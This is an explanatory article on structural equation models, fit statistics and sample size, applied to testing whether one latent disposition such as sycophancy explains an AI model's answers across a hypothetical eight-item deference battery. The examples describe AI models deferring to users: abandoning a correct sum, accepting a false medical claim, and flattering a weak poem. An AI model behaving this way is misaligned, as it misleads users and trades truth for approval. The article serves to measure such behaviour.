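# Testing whether a latent disposition explains an AI system's answers: structural equation models, fit statistics and sample size

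## What it means for one latent disposition to explain many answers

A structural equation model (SEM) is a set of equations that links quantities researchers can't observe directly, such as anxiety or intelligence, to quantities they can record, such as answers on a questionnaire. Psychologists use SEMs to check whether the questions in a test all measure the same thing, and in the past few years researchers have begun to run the same check on AI systems. Evaluators routinely describe a language model as cautious, truthful or sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of the truth) based on its answers to a long list of test prompts. In doing so, they treat many separate answers as evidence of a single property.

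A model might abandon a correct sum when the user objects, accept a false medical claim from someone who claims to be a doctor, and praise a weak poem because the user is proud of it. A single disposition to defer may explain all these answers, or training may have produced several unrelated habits, such as one way of handling corrections and another way of giving feedback. If there is one disposition, a single score is a fair summary, and an evaluator has some reason to expect deference on prompts outside the test. An average of unrelated habits doesn't describe any of them, and it can improve while one habit stays as bad as it was.

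Views differ on whether sycophancy is a single trait. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, treat it as a measurable trait that is one aspect of a broader suggestibility. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) proposes that it is a blend of more basic traits. Its experiment used steering vectors, directions in a model's internal activations that push its output towards a given trait. In small models of up to 3 billion parameters, the sycophancy vector was closest to the extraversion vector and had little or no relation to those for openness, conscientiousness or emotionality. The results are preliminary, and similarity between vectors is a different kind of evidence from correlation between answers.

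In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) examined how people's answers correlate. Participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot on statements such as "Showed excessive flattery". Among 295 raters, a model with three correlated factors (uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement) fitted the ratings on eight such statements significantly better than a single-factor model. Yet the three factors correlated at .44 to .58, and by the study's estimate a general factor still accounted for about 61 per cent of the variance in the total score, so a set of answers can evidently reflect both a general factor and several narrower ones.

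### Items, respondents and dispositions

An *item* is one question, prompt or scenario whose scored answer is a data point. A *respondent* is one row of the data: a person, an AI model, or one run or persona of an AI model. A *battery* is a set of items that the same respondents answer. The *sample size*, N, is the number of respondents, not the number of items or answers. This is easy to forget because one AI system can quickly produce thousands of answers. A *latent variable*, or *factor*, is an unobserved quantity that the analyst assumes causes the correlations among items.

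A *disposition* is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin call it latent because an evaluator has to infer it from patterns of behaviour across varied prompts, contexts and kinds of pressure. They count a consistent tendency to put the user's preference above the truth as a disposition, but not a single instance of agreement. The definition doesn't imply an inner life, so a model can be suggestible without holding beliefs.

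Consistent answers don't establish a common source, because a model might defer on every item of a battery for a different reason each time. If there is a common source, respondents who defer more than others on one item should also defer more on the remaining items, and by amounts that are related to one another in a definite way.

### The one-factor model

The simplest version of the hypothesis has one factor. It amounts to a regression equation whose predictor is invisible, as UCLA OARC, the research computing office of the University of California, Los Angeles, explains in a teaching seminar on the method. For any respondent and any item i:

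score = intercept + loading × factor + residual

yᵢ = τᵢ + λᵢη + εᵢ

The factor η is the respondent's position on the disposition, with zero for the average respondent, so the intercept τᵢ is the item's average score. The loading λᵢ is how many points the score rises for each unit of the factor. The residual εᵢ is the part of the score due to everything else, such as the topic, the wording and the randomness in how a language model picks its words. Suppose an item has an intercept of 4 and a loading of 2. A respondent 1.5 units above the average has an expected score of 7, and if the actual score is 6, the residual is −1. Intercepts, loadings and residuals differ from item to item, but "one disposition" means that the respondent's η is the same in every equation.

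The equation rules out very little until the analyst adds an assumption about the residuals. This assumption, called *local independence*, is that items are unrelated among respondents with the same value of the latent variable. For example, among equally deferential respondents, those who give in on the sum should be no more likely than the others to praise the poem.

A prediction about correlations follows. Put every item on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and give the factor a variance of 1 as well. The correlation between items i and j is now the average, over respondents, of (λᵢη + εᵢ)(λⱼη + εⱼ). Multiplying out gives four terms. Three of them contain a residual and average to zero, because the residuals are unrelated to the factor and to one another. The remaining term is λᵢλⱼη², and since η² averages 1:

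rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

If one latent disposition explains the answers to two standardised items, the items' correlation must equal the product of their loadings. In *Star graphs induce tetrad correlations*, Wermuth and Marchetti state that, for normally distributed variables, two items are locally independent exactly when their correlation equals this product.

Real items easily violate the assumption. In Rehani and colleagues' ratings, the statements "Disagreed with A's points" and "Questioned A's assumptions" correlated more strongly than their shared factor could explain, probably because they mean nearly the same thing. The same problem could arise in an AI battery if its author writes several prompts from one template.

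### The tetrad condition

Four items are enough to show how the prediction can fail. If items A, B, C and D have loadings of .8, .7, .6 and .5, their six correlations must be .56 (A with B), .48 (A with C), .40 (A with D), .42 (B with C), .35 (B with D) and .30 (C with D). The four items can be split into two pairs in three ways. Multiplying the correlations of the two pairs gives .168 each time, because each product contains all four loadings once (.8 × .7 × .6 × .5). The three products are equal whatever the loadings are, so an analyst can check this without knowing them.

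The idea that one factor underlies many tasks goes back to Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. Wermuth and Marchetti credit the equality of the products to him and his coauthors. A *tetrad* is the difference between two of the products. Bollen and Ting (1998), in *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads*, note that structural equation models typically imply that some tetrads vanish, meaning they equal zero in the population.

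Nothing forces real data to comply. UCLA OARC uses a questionnaire on anxiety about statistics software with 2,571 respondents. Two of its items concern statistics (it makes the respondent cry; the respondent dreams of attacks with correlation coefficients) and two concern computers (little experience with them; they all hate the respondent). With the statistics items as A and B and the computer items as C and D, the published correlations give these products:

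| Pairing | One-factor example | Questionnaire data |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | .56 × .30 = .168 | .44 × .51 = .224 |
| A with C, B with D | .48 × .35 = .168 | .22 × .41 = .090 |
| A with D, B with C | .40 × .42 = .168 | .31 × .28 = .087 |

The last two products nearly agree, and the top one is about two and a half times as large because the two computer items correlate at .51. If a single factor explained all four items, the other five correlations would imply a figure near .20. Even when the seminar fits one factor to all eight items of the questionnaire, the computer items' loadings of .49 and .65 imply a correlation of .32. Respondents apparently differ in how they feel about computers as well as about statistics.

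All six of those correlations are positive, and a casual reader of the table might well have concluded that one anxiety ran through the lot. Positive correlations are weak evidence for that. Wermuth and Marchetti give an example with just three items that correlate at .60, .50 and .10. The one-factor equations put the first item's loading at √(.60 × .50 / .10), or 1.73, and no correlation can exceed 1, so no single factor could have produced the figures. (Statisticians call such an impossible solution a Heywood case.)

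The products will never agree exactly in a finite sample, so the chi-square test checks whether they differ by more than chance would produce. Agreement shows that one factor could have generated the correlations, but not that one did.

Many AI evaluations score each answer only as pass or fail. Wermuth and Marchetti extend the tetrad condition to such binary items, at least when the latent variable is also binary. For a disposition that comes in degrees, analysts usually use item response theory (IRT), a family of models that express the probability of each answer as a function of the latent variable and the item's properties.

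The components of some composite scores need not correlate in any particular pattern. An index of socio-economic status, for example, adds up income and education, and income helps to make up status instead of resulting from it. Bollen and Ting (2000), in *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, use vanishing tetrads to distinguish items that a latent variable produces from items that produce the latent variable. An overall "safety score" that adds up unrelated checks may well be a useful index built from items of the second kind, but calling it a disposition would be a mistake.

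### Eight items on deference

Suppose an evaluator writes a battery of eight items to measure deference to the user, and scores each answer from 0 (the respondent holds its ground) to 10 (it gives way completely):

1. The user disputes a correct sum.
2. The user claims to be a doctor and states a false medical fact.
3. The user insists three times on a wrong historical date.
4. The user asks a question that rests on a false premise.
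5. The user is proud of a weak poem and asks for an opinion.
6. The user has resigned from a job to pursue a flawed business plan and asks for comments.
7. The user wants to hear that a quarrel was entirely the other person's fault.
8. The user states a political opinion and asks whether a poor argument for it is sound.

The *degrees of freedom* (df) are the number of ways the data can contradict the claim that one factor lies behind these items. They equal the number of distinct variances and covariances minus the number of free parameters. With p items there are p(p + 1)/2 variances and covariances, so eight items give 36 (8 variances and 28 covariances). The one-factor model has 16 free parameters, which are 8 loadings and 8 residual variances. The factor's variance is not among them because the factor has no natural unit, so the analyst fixes its variance at 1. That leaves 36 − 16 = 20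 degrees of freedom.

According to the *CFA Cheat Sheet* (2026) from the University of Washington's SMART Center, a model with negative df cannot be estimated, a model with zero df fits perfectly by construction, and only a model with positive df can be meaningfully tested for fit. A perfect fit at zero df is therefore not evidence for the model. Three items give 6 − 6 = 0 df, so they cannot test the fit of a one-factor model. Four items give 10 − 8 = 2 df, which are the tetrad condition again, since two equations are needed to make three products equal.

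The rival hypothesis is that respondents have one tendency to give way on facts (items 1 to 4) and another to flatter on judgements where the user has feelings at stake (items 5 to 8). In a two-factor model, items within a group still correlate at the product of their loadings, but a fact item and a judgement item correlate at λᵢ × φ × λⱼ, where φ is the correlation between the two factors. If every loading is .7 and φ is .4, correlations within a group are .49 and correlations across groups are about .20. The model has one more parameter than the one-factor model, which leaves 19 df. At φ = 1 it is equivalent to the one-factor model, and at φ = 0 the two tendencies are unrelated. The evaluator can therefore estimate how strongly the tendencies are related instead of choosing between a single disposition and separate habits.

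### Exploratory, confirmatory and full structural models

The two models above belong to *confirmatory factor analysis* (CFA), in which the analyst fixes the pattern of loadings before looking at the fit. For example, the analyst may let item 1 load on the fact factor and fix its loading on the flattery factor at zero. Boivin, Veilleux and colleagues (2026) describe CFA in *A tutorial on evaluating confirmatory factor analysis with lavaan and dynamic* as a way to quantify how well such a hypothesised structure fits the data. In *exploratory factor analysis* (EFA), every item may load on every factor, and the analyst looks for a simple pattern among the estimates. Joshi (2026) stresses in *SMARTStats 2 Foundations of Confirmatory Factor Analysis* that EFA produces a hypothesis but does not test it.

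A careful study runs EFA first and then CFA on a separate sample. Rehani and colleagues ran EFA on two samples of 291 raters and then CFA on 295 new raters who read new conversations. They also allowed the two near-synonymous statements to covary and refitted the model to the same 295 raters, which improved the fit. They rightly called that step exploratory. Under the SMART Center's rule, an analyst who respecifies a model to fix faults found in one sample should test the revised model on another.

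In a full SEM, latent variables also predict one another. Overall sycophancy ratings in the chatbot study correlated with ratings of the chatbot's empathy at .32 in one sample and .24 in the next. An analyst who suspected that an empathetic manner makes a chatbot seem sycophantic could measure each quality with its own items and add the equation sycophancy = β × empathy + remainder. Equations like this one, which relate factors to one another, form the structural part of an SEM. The equations that relate factors to items form the measurement part. If the measurement part is wrong, β has no clear meaning, so the analyst has to make the case for a single disposition before interpreting β.

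### Why one set of answers is not enough

Every correlation so far is calculated across respondents. Suppose one AI system answers the eight deference items once and scores 7, 8, 6, 9, 7, 8, 6 and 7. Its average of 7.25 is high, and a developer should probably worry about it. But with only one score on each item, the developer cannot tell whether high scores on item 1 go with high scores on item 2, so there is no correlation to compare with λᵢλⱼ. Adding another thousand items would not help, because there would still be only one respondent (N = 1).

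A hundred systems that all defer to the same degree would be no better. Even if each were grossly sycophantic, the factor would have no variance and the items would correlate at zero, because a deference factor describes how respondents differ. The intercepts capture the average level of deference. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin also want evaluators to check reliability, meaning that the same model gets similar estimates across repeated administrations, paraphrases and random seeds. That check needs only one system and can show that a score of 7.25 is stable, but it can't show whether the eight answers behind the score share a single source.

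The choice of rows therefore determines what a factor describes. In the work of Rehani and colleagues, each row is a person who judged one chatbot in one conversation. In the later studies, some chatbots were instructed to flatter the user and others to challenge the user, so the three factors summarise differences that come from the rater, the conversation and the chatbot's instructions. These factors describe how sycophantic a chatbot seems. For a factor to describe how deferentially AI systems answer, the rows have to be AI systems, or runs or personas of a single system if those can count as respondents.

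## 1969 to 1980: the chi-square test and its dependence on sample size

After choosing the respondents, an evaluator who thinks a single disposition explains their answers has to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations among those answers, then decide whether chance could explain the remaining difference between the reproduced and observed correlations. The Swedish statistician Karl Jöreskog developed the standard method for both steps in the late 1960s.

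*Testing a Simple Structure Hypothesis in Factor Analysis* (Jöreskog, 1966) let the analyst state in advance which loadings were zero and test that pattern. *A General Approach to Confirmatory Maximum Likelihood Factor Analysis* (Jöreskog, 1969) let the analyst fix any number of parameters at any values, estimate the rest by maximum likelihood and test the resulting model. For the eight deference items, this method can test the one-factor model, the model with separate factors for facts and flattery, and a version of the two-factor model in which the factors must be uncorrelated. *A General Method for Estimating a Linear Structural Equation* (Jöreskog, 1970) then applied maximum likelihood to systems of equations in which variables predict one another.

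### The discrepancy function

Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. If the scores are normally distributed, this amounts to making the following number as small as possible:

F = ln|Σ| − ln|S| + tr(SΣ⁻¹) − p

S is the items' sample covariance matrix. Σ is the covariance matrix that the model implies for given loadings and residual variances, and p is the number of items.

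The first two terms compare the determinants of two covariance matrices, |S| for the data and |Σ| for the model. A determinant measures how widely the scores on all the items spread jointly. It shrinks as items become more correlated, because correlated items partly repeat one another. For two standardised items with correlation r, it is 1 − r². The difference ln|Σ| − ln|S| is positive when the model implies more spread than the data have, and negative when it implies less.

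The third term is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of S multiplied by the inverse of Σ. If S and Σ are identical, the product has ones on its diagonal and its trace is p. Subtracting p, the fourth term, therefore makes F zero when the model reproduces the data perfectly.

Suppose two standardised items correlate at .50 and a model implies a correlation of .30. The determinants contribute ln(.91) − ln(.75) = .193, the trace minus p contributes −.132, and F is about .06. If the model implies .70 instead, the contributions are −.386 and .549, and F is about .16. F is never negative, even though either contribution can be, and it is zero only when Σ equals S. *Covariance Structure Analysis* (Bentler and Dudgeon, 1996) lists both properties among the requirements for any discrepancy function.

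In practice a computer starts from arbitrary parameter values, works out Σ and F, and adjusts the values until F stops falling, as Jöreskog (1978), in *Structural Analysis of Covariance and Correlation Matrices*, describes. The test statistic is the minimum of F multiplied by the sample size less one:

T = (N − 1)F

If the model is correct, T approximately follows a chi-square distribution with the model's degrees of freedom. The one-factor model for the deference battery has 20 df, so T should average about 20 and exceed 31.41 in only 5 per cent of samples. An evaluator who gets a larger value rejects the model at the 5 per cent level. Some programs multiply by N instead of N − 1. *Analytical power calculations for structural equation modeling* (Jak, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that N − 1 was the default in the older programs LISREL and EQS but is not in lavaan, a widely used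 R package. The choice hardly matters unless the sample is very small.

### What the test assumes

The chi-square distribution is the correct reference for T only if respondents are independent of one another, the scores are multivariate normal, N is large and the model is correctly specified. Correct specification is the hypothesis under test. If any of the other three conditions fails, T can be too large or too small for reasons unrelated to the number of dispositions.

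Normality is a strong requirement. Bentler and Dudgeon cite a 1989 survey by Micceri of 440 large-sample achievement and psychometric measures, all of which departed significantly from normality. They complain that researchers seldom check, and that programs print T whether or not it follows a chi-square distribution. Scores on the deference battery could easily violate the assumption, since many systems might not defer at all (0) or might defer completely (10), with few scores in between. The Satorra-Bentler correction is one common correction for non-normal scores.

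Independence is usually plausible for strangers answering a questionnaire, but much less so for a hundred AI systems if forty are variants of the same base model. N in the formula would then overstate how much information the sample contains.

In most research the scientist hopes to reject the null hypothesis, which typically states that a drug does nothing or that two groups don't differ. In the chi-square test of fit, the null hypothesis is the researcher's own model, so the researcher wants a p-value above .05. *Enhancing Model Fit Evaluation in SEM* (2023) contrasts this with ordinary regression. A small sample makes it hard to show that a drug works, but it makes it easy to claim that a model fits, because the test is unlikely to reject the model with so little data.

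### How the statistic grows with N

Eight prompts are very unlikely to reflect one disposition and nothing else. Suppose the one-factor model is slightly wrong, and its discrepancy would be F₀ = .05 even if the evaluator tested every respondent in the population. What value of T should the evaluator expect?

A chi-square variable with 20 df behaves like the sum of 20 squared standard normal variables. Each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so each square averages 1 and the sum averages 20. Misfit shifts the means of some of these variables away from zero. A variable with its mean shifted by δ has an average square of 1 + δ², so the sum now averages 20 plus the total of the squared shifts. Statisticians call that total the noncentrality parameter, λ (unrelated to the loadings λᵢ), and the shifted distribution a noncentral chi-square. The shifts measure misfit in units of sampling error,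 which shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so their squares grow in direct proportion to it:

λ = (N − 1)F₀

expected T = df + λ

The variance is 2df + 4λ, so T also becomes more variable as misfit increases. Jak and colleagues note that these results are approximations that hold for large samples and limited misfit.

*Power* is the probability that the test rejects a model that is in fact wrong. For the deference battery with F₀ = .05 and a critical value of 31.41, the noncentral distribution gives these figures:

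| N | λ | Expected T | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 5 | 25 | about 19% |
| 201 | 10 | 30 | about 40% |
| 421 | 21 | 41 | about 80% |
| 1,001 | 50 | 70 | over 99% |
| 5,001 | 250 | 270 | practically 100% |

The model is equally wrong in every row, but the likely conclusion changes with the number of respondents. With 101 respondents, the evaluator would probably report that a single disposition fits the data, and with 1,001 would almost certainly report that it doesn't. The psychologist David Kenny notes on his page about model fit that researchers often treat 200 respondents as a goal, but at that size the test would miss this misfit more than half the time.

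*A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals* (2024) fitted a one-factor model, also with 20 df, to the log-transformed response times of 744 people. After a Satorra-Bentler correction, the statistic was 60.35, close to the value of about 57 that the formula predicts for a misfit of .05 at that sample size.

### What a misfit of .05 looks like

The number .05 means little by itself, but Jak and colleagues describe a procedure, developed by Satorra and Saris, that connects it to a concrete alternative. The analyst specifies a population in which the model is false, calculates its covariances, and fits the false model to them as if they were data. Because these covariances contain no sampling error, any remaining discrepancy comes from misspecification, and multiplying it by the sample size gives λ.

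In a hypothetical population, deference has two sources, one for facts and one for flattery. All eight items have loadings of .7, and the two factors correlate at .9. Items on the same factor then correlate at .49, and items on different factors at .9 × .49, or .44. The best-fitting one-factor model implies a correlation of about .46 for every pair. Its discrepancy is .049, almost exactly the value in the table.

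The one-factor model reproduces every correlation to within .03, but with a thousand respondents the chi-square test would still reject it nearly every time. The rejection would be correct, because there are two factors. But systems that defer on facts would nearly always flatter too, so most evaluators would reasonably keep using a single score.

The same F₀ can also come from a more serious problem. For example, if two prompts are nearly identical, almost all the misfit may be in one correlation that is far higher than the model implies, while the other 27 fit well. T sums the misfit over the whole matrix, so it doesn't show how the misfit is distributed. Jöreskog's 1978 paper therefore advises inspecting the residuals, the gaps between observed and implied values, when T is large.

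MacCallum, Lee and Browne point out in their work on power analysis for these models that power depends on the effect size, the sample size and the significance level. An evaluator can calculate power before collecting any data, but must first decide how wrong the model would have to be to matter, which is the hard part. Jak and colleagues recommend giving the extra parameters the smallest values that would be of interest.

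### Comparing two models

The test of exact fit checks for any departure of the model from the data. Evaluators often want to compare a model with a particular rival, and a more focused test is available if the two models are nested. Two models are *nested* if fixing some parameters of the larger one produces the smaller one. The one-factor model of deference is nested within the two-factor model because it is the two-factor model with φ, the correlation between the factors, fixed at 1.

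The *chi-square difference test* subtracts the larger model's T from the smaller model's. If the extra restriction is true, the difference approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom for each parameter the restriction removes. (When the restriction fixes a correlation at its limit of 1, this holds only if the program can estimate values above 1.) Suppose the one-factor model gives T = 26 on 20 df and the two-factor model gives T = 19 on 19 df. The evaluator would accept either model on its own, since both statistics are below their critical values. But the difference of 7 on 1 df is well above the 5 per cent critical value of 3.84, so the evaluator would keep the second factor.

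The difference test is far more sensitive than the exact-fit test because it tests only one restriction. In the population with φ = .9, the two-factor model is exactly right, so all of λ goes into the difference. The exact-fit test has to detect the same misfit against the noise from 20 degrees of freedom instead of one. At N = 101, the exact-fit test rejects the one-factor model about 19 per cent of the time and the difference test about 61 per cent. To reach 80 per cent power, the exact-fit test needs about 420 respondents and the difference test fewer than 160.

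Jöreskog presents such tests as something to do once the validity of the larger model is reasonably well established. If neither model is adequate, a significant difference shows only that one is less bad than the other. The difference also grows with N, as T does, so a large enough sample would favour two factors even if they correlated at .99.

### Revising a model until it fits

When a model fails, the analyst wants to know which restriction is responsible. A *modification index*, also called a Lagrange multiplier test, is the estimated drop in chi-square if one fixed parameter were set free. The program calculates it from the model already fitted, so the analyst can check every fixed parameter without refitting the model. The index is usually compared with the chi-square distribution with 1 df, so a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5 per cent level when considered on its own.

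Analysts rarely look at modification indices one at a time. The one-factor model for eight items assumes that the residuals of all 28 pairs are uncorrelated, which gives 28 modification indices. Even if the model were exactly true, about 1.4 of them would exceed 3.84 by chance (28 × .05). A battery of 50 items has 1,225 pairs, and about 61 would look significant. An analyst who repeatedly frees the largest and refits the model will eventually reach an acceptable p-value with almost any starting model. That p-value no longer has its usual meaning, because the analyst chose the model using the same data that are supposed to test it.

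Evaluators can also easily invent a reason for each change after seeing it. When Rehani and colleagues let two statements about a chatbot covary, the statements' wording provided a plausible explanation. An evaluator who found a high index for the disputed sum and the weak poem could probably think of an explanation too.

Jöreskog wrote that if adding parameters makes chi-square fall by much more than the loss in degrees of freedom, the improvement is probably real. If the drop is close to that loss, the analyst is "capitalizing on chance". This advice is sensible for a few planned changes but too lenient after a long search, because the largest of many indices will tend to be large even if the model is already correct. It is safer to test the revised model on another sample, which is the SMART Center's rule and which Jöreskog also recommended.

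*Improved LM Test for Robust Model Specification Searches in Covariance Structure Analysis* (2023) used a refined version of the Lagrange multiplier test to search for a model, then fitted the suggested model to simulated random samples of 100 to 10,000 from a known population. As the samples grew, the average chi-square statistic settled at 245, the model's degrees of freedom, and the rejection rate settled at 5 per cent, as theory predicts for a correct model. In samples below 500 the statistic was too high, because the chi-square distribution is only a large-sample approximation. Evaluators of AI systems don't have a known population to draw on, but they can divide their respondents in two before looking at any modification index and keep one half for the final test.

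### Bentler and Bonett's objection

Researchers knew about the sample-size problem from the start. A guide to the SEM program Amos, hosted on ManualsOnline, quotes Cochran describing the problem for goodness-of-fit tests in 1952. It also quotes Jöreskog's 1969 paper, in which he conceded that exact fit may be unrealistic for most test data and that a large enough sample would show any non-trivial model to be false. The guide offers the quotations to readers who "encounter resistance" to the idea, so evidently not everyone had accepted it.

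Bentler and Bonett gave the best-known statement of the sample-size problem in *Psychological Bulletin* in 1980. They observed that in large samples "virtually any model tends to be rejected as inadequate", while in small samples several competing models might be equally acceptable. They added that the usual procedure amounts to trying to prove the null hypothesis, and that a researcher can make chi-square small by collecting less data. They proposed supplementing the test with indices that compare the model with a baseline in which the items are unrelated, an idea that led to the CFI.

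Some statisticians go further and argue that testing exact fit is pointless because the answer is already known. Bentler and Dudgeon, for example, write that the exact null hypothesis never holds. *Model Assessment Tools for a Model False World* (Lindsay and Liu, 2009) starts from the same premise and uses the test's dependence on N to measure how good a model is. A model's score is the largest sample size at which data generated from it would still pass for data from the real process. If the criterion is at least a 50% chance that the test does not reject the model, the one-factor model of deference with F₀ = .05 meets it up to about N = 250.

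These are good arguments against treating a non-significant result as proof that a model is correct, and against discarding a useful approximation because of one p-value. They don't justify ignoring a significant result. A large sample makes existing misfit easier to detect, but it doesn't create misfit. If one factor explained the eight items, T would average about 20 with either five hundred or five thousand respondents. When the background assumptions hold, a significant chi-square is evidence that the model is misspecified. A non-significant one is much weaker evidence that the model is correct, and with 101 respondents it is hardly evidence at all.

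Researchers often overlook this asymmetry. *A New Fit Assessment Framework for Common Factor Models Using Generalized Residuals* notes that many would dismiss its chi-square of 60.35 because the sample of 744 is large. But a correct model should give about 20, its degrees of freedom, at any large N, so the excess of 40 needs an explanation. Dividing that excess by N − 1 gives an estimated misfit of .054, which does not grow with the sample and which the RMSEA expresses per degree of freedom. Whether .054 is tolerable depends on its source. If it reflects two factors that correlate at .9, a single score loses little, but if it comes from a few duplicated items, the score counts the same behaviour several times.

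## 1973 to 1999: fit indices and their conventional cutoffs

From the 1970s, psychometricians who accepted that no model is exactly true began to ask how wrong a model is and how precisely the data can show this. They called their measures fit indices. Kenny (2024), in *Measuring Model Fit*, writes that there are now hundreds, but most papers report the TLI, RMSEA, CFI and SRMR.

When exact-fit tests became practical, analysts used them to decide how many factors to keep. They tested a model with few factors, added one each time the test rejected the model, and stopped at the first model it did not reject. James Steiger and John Lind objected in 1980 that, outside artificial examples, a factor model practically never fits a population perfectly. They proposed instead to estimate how bad the fit is in the population and put a confidence interval around the estimate, as TIBCO's Statistica documentation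 explains in *Noncentrality-Based Indices of Fit*.

The eight deference items can illustrate the first three indices. Suppose 1,001 respondents answer them and the one-factor model gives a chi-square of 70 on 20 df. The analyst also fits a *baseline model*, in which the items have variances but no correlations. It has 8 free parameters, which leaves 36 − 8 = 28 df, and its chi-square is 1,028. A correct model's chi-square equals its degrees of freedom on average. The one-factor model exceeds that average by 50 and the baseline model by 1,000. Dividing these excesses by N − 1 gives estimated misfits of .05 and 1.00.

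### TLI: Tucker and Lewis, 1973

Ledyard Tucker and Charles Lewis proposed the first of the four indices. In a history of their paper, Lewis (2016) recalls that Tucker wanted to respond to Jöreskog's 1967 proposal to choose the number of factors by significance tests. Lewis had learned maximum likelihood factor analysis from Jöreskog at Princeton, and Tucker invited him to criticise the draft from that point of view.

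They borrowed the idea from an earlier dispute about scaling people's preferences. Frederick Mosteller had proposed a chi-square test for such models in 1951, and in 1958 Harold Gulliksen and John Tukey replied with a "reliability" coefficient, the share of the total variance associated with the model. In one of Mosteller's examples, the model passed the chi-square test but had a reliability of only .73. In a larger data set, the model failed the test badly, with a chi-square of 126.76 on 28 df, even though it described the data much better, with a reliability of about .95.

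Tucker and Lewis's version for factor analysis, now called the Tucker-Lewis index, compares the ratios of chi-square to degrees of freedom (m is the model and b the baseline):

TLI = (χ²_b/df_b − χ²_m/df_m) / (χ²_b/df_b − 1)

The 1 in the denominator is the average ratio for a correct model. In the example, the ratio is 36.7 for the baseline and 3.5 for the one-factor model, so the TLI is (36.7 − 3.5)/(36.7 − 1), or .93. This means the one-factor model has 93 per cent less misfit per degree of freedom than the baseline.

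Tucker and Lewis had modest hopes for their index. They ended their paper by advising analysts to choose the number of factors based on the size of the loadings and the meaningfulness of the results. Lewis writes that neither of them followed up on the index. Tucker later remarked that fit measures could help but could also mislead, "especially the global ones". By April 2016 Google Scholar listed 4,094 citations of the paper, which Lewis attributes partly to programs that print the index automatically.

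### RMSEA: Steiger and Lind, 1980

Steiger and Lind presented their index at the Psychometric Society's meeting in Iowa City. *Notes on the Steiger–Lind (1980) Handout* (Steiger, 2016) reproduces the handout they gave to everyone at the talk.

They started from the population misfit F₀, which the excess of chi-square over its degrees of freedom estimates. TIBCO gives two reasons for not reporting it directly. F₀ is in squared units, and it favours complicated models, because an analyst can nearly always reduce it by adding parameters. Dividing by the degrees of freedom penalises the extra parameters, and taking the square root undoes the squaring:

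RMSEA = √(F₀/df), which the analyst estimates as √[(χ² − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

The estimate is zero if chi-square is smaller than its degrees of freedom. In the example it is √(50/20,000), or .05. One can read the estimate roughly as the typical size of a standardised residual for each way the data could have contradicted the model.

An older habit was to accept a model if the ratio of chi-square to degrees of freedom fell below a fixed number, such as 2. But when a model is wrong, the ratio grows with sample size. An RMSEA of .05 corresponds to a ratio of 1.25 with 101 respondents, about 2 with 400 and 3.5 with 1,001. A fixed limit therefore becomes stricter as the evaluator collects more data.

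*Alternative Ways of Assessing Model Fit* (Browne and Cudeck, 1992) clarified what RMSEA measures by distinguishing two errors. The *error of approximation* is the gap between the population and the model with the best possible loadings. The *overall error* is the gap between the population and the model with loadings estimated from a sample. Adding respondents brings the estimated loadings closer to the best ones, but it doesn't correct a model that assumes one disposition when there are two. RMSEA estimates the error of approximation, so it does not systematically grow with N.

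The usual cutoffs also come from Browne and Cudeck, who thought that an RMSEA of about .05 or less indicated a close fit and one of about .08 or less a reasonable error. They admitted that the .05 figure rests on "subjective judgment" (quoted in the Amos guide on ManualsOnline) and defended it only as more reasonable than requiring an RMSEA of exactly zero.

### CFI: Bentler, 1990

Bentler and Bonett's 1980 paper had introduced the normed fit index (NFI), the proportion by which the model reduces the baseline's chi-square. In the example, it is (1,028 − 70)/1,028, or .93. With 101 respondents from the same population, the expected chi-squares would be about 25 and 128, and the NFI would drop to .80. It would drop even though the model is no worse, because the degrees of freedom would make up a larger part of each chi-square.

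Bentler (1990), in *Comparative fit indexes in structural models*, objected that such indices do not estimate any known property of the population. He subtracted the degrees of freedom from each chi-square before comparing them:

CFI = 1 − (χ²_m − df_m) / (χ²_b − df_b)

The analyst sets negative differences to zero, which keeps the CFI between 0 and 1. In this example the CFI is 1 − 50/1,000, or .95. With the expected chi-squares for 101 respondents, it is 1 − 5/100, also .95.

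The CFI and TLI use the same four numbers but penalize extra parameters differently. Freeing one parameter raises the CFI if chi-square falls by more than 1. In this example, it raises the TLI and improves the RMSEA only if chi-square falls by more than 3.5, the current ratio of chi-square to degrees of freedom. Kenny considers the CFI's penalty for extra parameters too low and prefers the TLI, though researchers report the CFI more often. He recommends reporting only one of the two because they are highly correlated.

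### Why RMSEA can pass while CFI fails

Rearranging the formula for RMSEA gives χ² − df = RMSEA² × df × (N − 1), for the baseline as well as the model. When both expressions go into the formula for the CFI, N − 1 cancels:

1 − CFI = (RMSEA_m² × df_m) / (RMSEA_b² × df_b)

In the example, the baseline's RMSEA is √(1,000/28,000), or .189, and the right-hand side is (.0025 × 20)/(.0357 × 28), or .05. For the TLI, the degrees of freedom cancel too, leaving 1 − TLI = RMSEA_m²/RMSEA_b².

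The CFI therefore depends on how badly the baseline fits as well as on how well the model does. The baseline assumes that the items are uncorrelated, so it fits badly when they correlate strongly and quite well when they hardly correlate. van Laar and Braeken (2021), in *Understanding the Comparative Fit Index*, accordingly describe the baseline's misfit as the yardstick of the CFI. The table holds the misfit of the one-factor model at .05 and changes only the typical correlation among the eight items:

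| Typical correlation | Baseline RMSEA | Model RMSEA | CFI | TLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| .15 | .12 | .05 | .88 | .83 |
| .20 | .16 | .05 | .93 | .90 |
| .25 | .19 | .05 | .95 | .93 |
| .45 | .31 | .05 | .98 | .97 |

An evaluator who relied on RMSEA would accept all four models, but one who required a CFI of at least .90 would reject the model in the top row, although it is no further from the population than the others.

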